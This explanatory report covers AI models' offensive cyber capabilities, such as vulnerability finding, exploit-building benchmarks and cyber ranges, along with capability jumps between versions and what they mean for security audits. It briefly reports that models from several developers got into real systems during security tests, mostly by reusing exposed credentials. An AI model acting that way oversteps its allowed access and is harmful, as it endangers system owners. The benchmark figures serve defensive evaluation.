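# Sudden capability jumps between AI model versions and the limits of one-off security audits

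## Security audits, AI models that find software flaws, and the argument linking them

A software security audit examines a program or network for flaws an attacker could use. Many organisations audit once before launch, or at long fixed intervals, and rely on the result until the next audit. During 2026, general-purpose AI models became able to find such flaws in large numbers, and some new versions did far better on security tests than their predecessors. Some people in the security industry therefore argue that a one-off audit loses much of its value whenever a stronger model appears, and that automated testing should be continuous instead.

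Orchard, the newest private payment system in the digital currency Zcash, hides balances and amounts and has run since May 2022. It went through multiple audits, according to the security firm BlockSec, and years of scrutiny by expert cryptographers. On 28 May 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.8. The next day the security engineer Taylor Hornby, working with that model, found a flaw that had been in Orchard from the start and would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that no cryptographic check can settle whether anyone had already exploited the flaw, because Orchard hides the amounts. Developers deployed a fix within days, but Unchained reported that Zcash's price fell 31% in 24 hours around the disclosure.

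The flaw was the same on 29 May as it had been during the audits, but Hornby had a newer tool. This suggests that the newer model mattered, but it doesn't show that earlier models would have failed. Hornby had also been using AI tools on Zcash since April, had built custom software to direct them, and had aimed a highly targeted review at the component that contained the flaw. Neither Wilcox and colleagues nor the developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, compares Opus 4.8 with an older model on the same task. Some audits of the period may not have covered the flawed component. NCC Group (2023), for instance, reported several weaknesses in a different piece of Zcash software, which is little evidence about code outside that review. After the fix, Anthropic audited the Zcash protocol with Mythos, a model stronger at security work than Opus 4.8, and found no other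 serious bugs, according to The Cryptonomist (2026), although a later model might still find some.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method for using one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. The Orchard flaw was a zero-day for four years. Once the maintainers publish a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, but it still endangers every machine without the fix installed.

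Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. An attacker needs both, so *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, assesses them separately. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary analysis tools and no specific instructions, and it found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Yet *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests the same model had a near-zero success rate at building exploits unaided. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April as a leap in both skills, still showed a gap between them. It found flaws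 in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

The distinction also matters to software owners. An owner with a hundred reported flaws wants to know which ones an attacker could use, and reading the code does not always settle this. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have judged unexploitable from the source code alone. Only an attempt to build an exploit showed that the flaw gave an outsider complete control of a server.

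The flaws a model finds also depend on how people run it, including which checkpoint, scaffold and token budget they use. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and later checkpoints of one model can differ in ability. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on a task, and so how much effort it can make. Effort can determine whether a model finds a flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, and a tester who stopped after fifty runs would quite likely have missed the flaw.

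### Auditing software and testing models

People use the word "audit" for two kinds of examination with different purposes. A software audit looks for what an attacker could break in a particular program or network. The auditors review the code or stage a simulated attack (a penetration test), and their findings apply to the versions and components they examined, within the limits of their method. Even mathematical proofs have such limits. The firm zkSecurity proved the soundness of Orchard's circuits, the part of the system that checks hidden transactions, but noted that its proof covers a more primitive representation of the circuits than the one Zcash's own software library produces.

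A capability test measures what an AI model can attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack can do no harm. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI counts how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes on its own, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them all. Ranges like this have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model could successfully attack a well-guarded network.

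A software audit goes out of date when the owner changes the code. It can also go out of date while the code stays the same, if attackers gain better tools than the auditors had. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how auditors' own tools have changed. The security firm Trail of Bits was preparing to review the Miden VM, a system with its own programming language and almost no tools for inspecting it. Before the code review began, AI agents spent six months building those tools and a formal model of the system. The tools found real vulnerabilities, including one that would have let an attacker steal users' funds. Dahlgren believes the firm could not have worked this way two years earlier. Even a careful audit from 2024 may therefore have left out searches that are now practical.

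A capability test can go out of date when a developer releases a new model, or when a model changes but keeps its name. Epoch AI traced some of the dispute over Mythos Preview to confusion between two versions of the model. Several benchmark results came from an early checkpoint that was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. The view that the two companies' models differed little was accurate only for the early checkpoint. Many of the benchmarks in that comparison were also close to saturated, meaning that the models scored too near the maximum for the results to separate them. An old score can also understate what an unchanged model can do with a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

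### The argument in five steps

Continuous evaluation means automated testing at short intervals or whenever the software, the model or the tools change. Each step in the following argument for it rests on a different kind of evidence.

1. The ability to find or exploit flaws can rise abruptly between model versions. The evidence that bears on this is a comparison of successive versions on the same tasks, under the same conditions. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result concerns ability and not what the public versions will agree to do. A range that a model either solves or fails can make a gain look more sudden than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6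 Astra*, from a firm that tests models on real software and hardware, gives a more graded picture: compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the hardest.

2. Nobody can reliably date the rise in advance. Here the useful evidence is a forecast that someone made before a release and checked afterwards. AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. There is also a reason to expect surprises. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which came out of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer that is not aiming at a skill has no schedule for it. Still, one missed expectation is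 thin support for a claim about forecasting in general.

3. An audit shows only what its testers could find with the tools of that date. Repeat audits of unchanged code bear on this, and so do trials of different tools on the same code. The security company Echo ran three models over the same versions of three open-source projects, with the same scaffold and the same checking process. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 121 distinct potential issues remained after filtering. All three models found just one of them, and 100 came from a single model each. Echo is a vendor, the issues are potential ones, and chance differences between runs may account for part of the spread. Even so, a clean report from any one of these models would have been poor evidence that the code was clean.

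4. Attackers may gain the new ability before the next scheduled audit. This turns on two lengths of time, the interval between audits and the delay before a new ability reaches people who would misuse it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in order to lengthen that delay. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found that attackers rely on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports. Open models are ones that anyone can download and run, so a developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. In the Zcash case a single day separated the release of the model from the discovery.

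5. So owners and developers should repeat their tests whenever models improve. This is a recommendation, and the first four steps could all be true without establishing it. It also needs evidence about what repeated tests catch, what they cost, and whether anyone can repair what they turn up. Boosty Labs, a vendor with an interest in the answer, argues that a single audit gives a snapshot and not ongoing security. But in April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview. More frequent searching adds little protection where repair is the bottleneck.

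This argument depends less on abruptness than it may seem to. An old audit would still lose value month by month if models improved smoothly, but an owner could then compensate by auditing at shorter fixed intervals. Abrupt gains and unknown dates together favour running a new round of tests with each model release.

### The rival view

Others read the same record as steady progress. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that it "continues a trajectory of meaningful improvements", though they also warned that progress could become quite fast. Some new versions add little. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, but its predecessor GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe ones, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. Someone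 who had audited those products with GPT-5.5 would have had no strong reason to repeat the audit with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, the later model in Irregular's tests, did not follow this pattern, and releases like it are hard to reconcile with steady progress.

A second objection is that most real attacks do not need zero-days. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real systems while undergoing security tests. Most of them used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Meanwhile, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in a single month. By early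 November experts had seen no corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The rise may only be delayed, and the NCSC's chief executive expects the number of incidents to climb.

This seems to imply that ordinary security practice matters more than the frequency of audits. The NCSC comes close to this position, though it accepts that the models have made a leap. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which appeared on the day of the Zero Energy result, holds that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, but none of its advice is new. It wants organisations to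 expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The disagreement is largely about whether attackers are short of flaws to use. As long as many organisations leave known vulnerabilities open for weeks, an attacker has little need of a zero-day, and a company that pays for a new audit before installing last month's fixes is probably spending its money in the wrong order. The case for a new audit is stronger for organisations that already do the basics well. It is stronger still for software like Zcash, where one unknown flaw could have undermined the whole currency and prompt patching by users would not have helped until someone found it.

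## What counts as a jump in capability and how gradual progress can produce one

People who call AI progress in security "non-linear" may mean any of four things. Capability may grow exponentially at a steady rate. A single model may perform far above the trend, after which progress continues at the old pace. The pace may change permanently. Or a skill that was already improving may become good enough to be useful for the first time. Each can leave an old audit out of date, but they call for different responses from the system's owner. One surprising test result is usually compatible with several of them.

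### Four meanings of "non-linear"

Steady exponential growth is predictable. The best-known example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a study from the research organisation METR, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days at a 50% success rate and about every 204 days at 80%. Such growth seems to explode on an ordinary graph but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, horizons grow nearly sixfold in a year, but an owner who knows this can plan for it by auditing more often.

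In a one-off departure from the trend, one model is well above the trend line, and its successors improve from that new level at the old rate. An owner would want an extra audit when that model appears and could then return to the earlier schedule.

After a lasting change of slope, the earlier schedule would stay too slow. Epoch AI reports such a change across models in general, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The date of a change can therefore be uncertain by several months, even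 in hindsight. With few data points, it is also hard to tell a change of slope from a change of level. Epoch AI fits eight candidate curves to the same data, including a single straight line, a line with one break, and separate lines for reasoning and other models, which allow both slope and level to change at once.

A jump can also happen when a gradually improving skill crosses a practical threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but none could compete with ocean liners on that route until one had the range to cross about 1,600 miles of water. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane already had a top speed close to the record average for liners in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of ships.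 Aeroplanes then got faster for years, but those gains only showed up in the transatlantic speed record when Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Some threshold crossings are predictable. A ballistic missile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast that weapons delivery would suddenly become much faster once rockets reached that speed. The forecaster would have needed to know both the trend and the threshold.

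A jump is a gain between successive versions that is large compared with the earlier trend on a stated measure. It may later prove to be the start of a steeper trend, and it may have happened because gradual progress crossed a threshold. Any claim of a jump has to name the measure. For example, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic but not in the speed of aeroplanes.

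### Measuring how far ahead of trend a result is

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a departure from a past trend by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the development came 95 years early. Because the method subtracts the time that has passed, a century's progress in one step after a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity.

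The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100. It also judges whether each one is "robust", meaning it clearly departs from a well-established trend. A point far from the trend line is less remarkable when the data are sparse and noisy.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Large, robust discontinuities appeared in 32% of the trends, but this is at best an upper limit for technology in general because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The survey's two AI trends, the error rate in an image recognition contest and the rating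 of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Progress in chess was so smooth that a rating four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out.

Whether an advance counted as a jump depended heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they did not clearly improve on the cost-effectiveness of ordinary explosives. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per trend in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 in other measures. A model's result on one cyber range is probably closer to a product feature than to a measure of the harm an attacker could do with the model.

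The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came roughly 400 years early if ship weight is assumed to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early when compared with warships of the period, which had been growing along an even steeper curve.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in growth rate. Of the 15 trends with such a change, 14 had at least one at the same time as a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it applies to AI, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, and so to audit more often as well as to run an extra audit. However, AI Impacts usually leaves its expected growth rate unchanged after one discontinuity and raises it after two in a row.

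Ten years is far too coarse a unit for AI models. On a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, a result would have to be nearly fifty million times the prediction to arrive ten years early. The same method works in months, however:

months ahead of trend = doubling time × log₂(observed ÷ predicted)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the prediction and the result, and multiplying it by the doubling time converts it to months. Suppose the doubling time is 4.7 months, the trend predicts a time horizon of two hours for a new model, and testers measure eight hours. The result is four times the prediction, or two doublings, so the model is 2 × 4.7 = 9.4 months ahead of the trend. The time since the last model doesn't need to be subtracted, because the prediction already accounts for it.

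The answer depends heavily on the doubling time and on how far the true horizon exceeds the prediction. With a doubling time of seven months, the same eight-hour result would be 14 months ahead. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, if the testers can say only that the true horizon is between two and eight times the prediction, the result is between 4.7 and 14.1 months ahead. The formula also needs a measure that can keep doubling, so it works for time horizons but not for success rates, since a rate of 60% cannot double.

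A result four times the prediction is easily confused with a result four times the previous version's. If 9.4 months had passed since the previous version, a fourfold gain would be exactly on trend. A customer who compared only the two versions would still see a large leap, and an audit done with the older one would be just as outdated as if the gain had exceeded the trend. But someone who knew the trend could have scheduled the next audit in advance.

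### How smooth gains produce sudden success

Setting a pass mark is the simplest way to make gradual progress look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with a score that rises evenly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If a test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, its results will switch abruptly from failure to success even though the score keeps rising evenly.

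Long tasks have a similar effect. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model completes 32 steps in a row, and it has the same independent chance *p* of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole attack is then *p*³². The table gives this chance for four values of *p*, along with two other quantities that follow from the same assumptions.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds |
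|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 97% | 38% | 20.1 | 99% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 | over 99.9% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% barely changes the completion rate, while raising it from 90% to 97% adds 35 percentage points. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see almost nothing and then a jump. The average number of completed steps more than doubles between 80% and 90%, so recording it would have given the tester some warning.

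In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. On the same assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*), which is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 138 at 99.5%. Halving a small error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so gains that look trivial on a test of single steps can have large effects on long tasks.

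The assumption of independence fails in several ways, most obviously because a model may be able to retry. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices when it has failed, and gets one more independent try. Its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 72.5%, with no change in underlying skill. A scaffold that lets a model check and repeat its work could therefore produce a jump without a new model. On a network with active defenders, a failed step might set off an alarm, making the second try less useful.

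Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them over many turns to look up words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The more mistakes the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

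Reasoning models have such problems too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two of them a shorter and a longer task that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those shared steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to account for much of the difference. A reliability figure from short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

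Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes the simple formula err in the opposite direction. If a model has 99% reliability per step on half of a set of 32-step tasks and 80% on the other half, it will complete about 36% of the set. Using the average reliability of 89.5%, the formula would predict 3%.

This last problem has complicated research on time horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work a task would take a human, so its 50% horizon is a half-life. A model with a five-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task 6% of the time, one with a ten-hour horizon 25%, and one with a 20-hour horizon 50%. The proposal also implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had found it to be between a sixth and a quarter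 as long. Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

Zhao shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish this either. If every task had a constant risk of failure but some tasks were riskier than others, the combined curve would look the same, because successes on long tasks would come mostly from the less risky ones. The curve is even compatible with a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these possibilities, but only under further assumptions. The 32-step calculation explains why completion rates can rise steeply, but its percentages are not a forecast for a real network.

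### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper plots published scores from five families of models against the computation used in training. On eight tasks where the models saw at most a few examples in the prompt, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers was close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the LaMDA family, accuracy rose at 68 billion.

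Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted these abilities. As an example, they cited a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was to blame. But PaLM, a later model of the same general design, succeeded once it had 540 billion parameters.

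"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledged the main objection to its own thesis, that a test requiring an exact match can make a series of small gains look like a sudden jump. For six tasks, the paper also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, and found that it improved even at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat. But it described scoring as at best an incomplete explanation, since sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete.

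Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the objection their central claim. Their model of an exact-match test is the 32-step calculation with tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model produces, in place of steps. If each token is correct with probability *p*, an answer of *L* tokens is correct with probability of about *p* to the power *L*. They acknowledge that the tokens are not really independent. They tested the idea in three ways:

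- They asked four models of the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump with size on the longer answers. When the researchers took the same outputs and counted the wrong tokens instead, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models proved to be above chance on the original measure, so some of their apparent zeros had come from tests too small to register rare successes.
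- They reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. For the LaMDA family they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.
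- They produced jumps on purpose in image models that had never shown any. One way was to give credit only if a model classified every image in a group correctly.

The second result answers the point about classification, since a multiple-choice question has a pass mark but no chain of steps. But Schaeffer and colleagues conclude less than their title suggests. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

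Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully rule out emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a direct counterexample in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested checkpoints from the middle of training on two collections of exam questions and compared the scores with each checkpoint's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Scores began to climb only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. This happened with ordinary accuracy and also with two smoother measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score.

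### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies trained the same model many times, which neither side had done. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing almost completely. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if the smaller model fell in the failing cluster and the larger one in the successful cluster.

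Zhao, Qin and colleagues also found two clusters in a language model. They reset part of a half-billion-parameter model, retrained it 80 times, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. With a suitable mix of training data, one group of copies failed even to answer in the right format, while the other group reliably used it. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, so a pass mark cannot fully explain them. On this account, individual models really do jump, but the probability of a jump changes smoothly. This is little help in forecasting frontier models, because their developers cannot afford to train each one a hundred times, so the public sees only one draw from each distribution.

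In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside language models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each size and checkpoints throughout training. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied between seeds, but larger models improved earlier on average. The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use. Copying the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the rise recovered most of the gain. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and predicting one word is much simpler than building an exploit. Still, the result provides a mechanism for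 abrupt learning that does not depend on how the task is scored.

Abrupt gains may still be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) looked for an early sign that forms inside a model before an ability appears, and used it to predict when the ability would arrive in each training run. Howe fixed the method before the final tests on two new configurations. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in ten of ten runs on one configuration and nine of ten on the other, with no false alarms. However, the experiments used small models in controlled settings, and Howe notes that publicly released checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs. An outside tester who sees only finished models could not use the method.

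Forecasts from smoother measures have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with training loss on only 18 of them. The other 28 included some sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks on which larger models did worse and tasks with noisy results or no trend. Changes in the experimental set-up could also make a predictable task unpredictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen measures reduce such irregularities but do not eliminate them. It also reports that training loss tracks ability well as long as the training data stay the same. The data usually change between successive commercial models.

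Some forecasters use the record of released models instead of training loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's general ability rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict scores on particular benchmarks, including one for cybersecurity. This works only if the particular skill keeps its usual relation to general ability, and a jump in one skill breaks that relation. The paper also warns that its forecasts may be too low because they leave out gains from letting models compute for longer on each task.

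The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, though researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are. In one of its examples, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, so a change in how people used the models caused the jump.

### When only a complete exploit counts

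Schaeffer and colleagues' reply is persuasive for arithmetic, where getting three of four digits right shows more skill than getting none. It is less reassuring in security, because an exploit that almost works does not give an attacker control of the machine. Partial attacks can do some damage, and a crash may be all an attacker wants, but for many purposes the victim's loss is close to all or nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences. For a server's owner, the relevant measure is whether the exploit works, which can change abruptly even if every underlying skill has grown smoothly.

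The mirage argument still has some force as a claim about prediction. If reliability per step rises gradually, testers who measure it can see a threshold approaching. They need tests that record partial progress, and enough attempts to detect rare successes. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A report that an older model "never" solved a range may therefore exaggerate the gap between that model and its successor.

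An attacker's threshold also depends partly on cost. In the 32-step example, a model with 90% reliability per step needs about 29 attempts on average for one success, while a model with 97% needs fewer than three. If each attempt cost $1,000, the average cost of a working exploit would fall from about $29,000 to under $3,000. Whether that changes an attacker's behaviour depends on what the exploit is worth to them. A skilled attacker may reach the threshold earlier, because they can finish the steps at which the model fails.

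Thresholds also differ between victims. Each network may go from safe to exploitable quite suddenly, but if thousands of networks have defences of varying strength, the number that a typical attacker can break into will grow more gradually. National incident counts could then rise slowly while individual owners face abrupt changes.

All this gives some reason to expect sharper gains in building exploits than in finding flaws. A model that improves a little will probably find a few more flaws, and each one it reports is useful to maintainers even if the model can do nothing more with it. An exploit is useful to an attacker only when every step in it works.

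## Evidence from exploit development: how much each new model version added

The widest published gap between one model and the next comes from a test on the Firefox browser. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to build exploits for vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced 181 and made partial progress in 29 more attempts. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in Firefox 148. The models did not have to find the flaws again, so the test measured only exploit development.

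Luck cannot explain the difference between Opus 4.6's two exploits and Mythos Preview's 181. If both models had about the same number of attempts, and Opus 4.6 would on average have produced seven exploits, Mythos Preview would still have been about 25 times as successful. However, 181 is the number of successful attempts, not of different flaws, and attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The test also covered only one component of one browser, the JavaScript engine, and an attacker who controls it still has to get past other defences.

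Anthropic's second test covers far more software and requires the model to find the flaw itself. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash from each run, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, which gives an attacker complete control over what the program does next. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code. Opus 4.6 and a related model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, all ten in fully patched software.

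Crashes in the lower tiers therefore rose two- to fourfold, depending on whether the older models' two counts overlap, while results in tier 5, the top tier, went from none to ten. We would expect this pattern if modest gains at each step make complete exploits possible quite suddenly. But it is weaker evidence of a large gain than the Firefox test, because a model that averages three tier 5 results per 7,000 runs will sometimes produce none. The true gain in tier 5 could therefore be little more than threefold.

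Carlini and colleagues think these gains were a by-product of general improvements rather than explicit training, and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. If they are right, any new version designed to be better at programming may also be better at writing exploits.

### Two public benchmarks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure it. Two such tests had appeared by late May, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both.

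Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome and Edge browsers. A model receives the vulnerable version and the fix, and has 300 turns to build an exploit against V8 with its usual defences on. A program then checks for 16 abilities that the exploit might give an attacker. The highest is code execution, the ability to run any code inside the engine. Mythos Preview achieved it on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model achieved it on any of them with the same scaffold, though one did on two with a proprietary scaffold.

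The intermediate scores make this gain look less abrupt. All the models could trigger the flaws, and those from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to acquire some of the abilities that a complete exploit needs. Had ExploitBench existed in February, testers would have seen Opus 4.6 earn intermediate scores, although they could not have known how soon a successor would earn the highest ones. Lee also examined a few of the successful exploits. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. It used a plan that Lee had once discussed with another exploit's author, and which the two had dismissed as too complex.

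ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, is broader, with 898 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. A model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to achieve code execution with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. If any route to code execution counts, the totals are 226 and 36, and the newer model's advantage falls from about ten times to about six.

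Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, although the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts. ExploitGym also lets each developer's models use that developer's recommended scaffold, so comparisons between companies partly reflect differences in scaffolds. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both ran with Anthropic's coding scaffold, so the comparison between them is easier to interpret.

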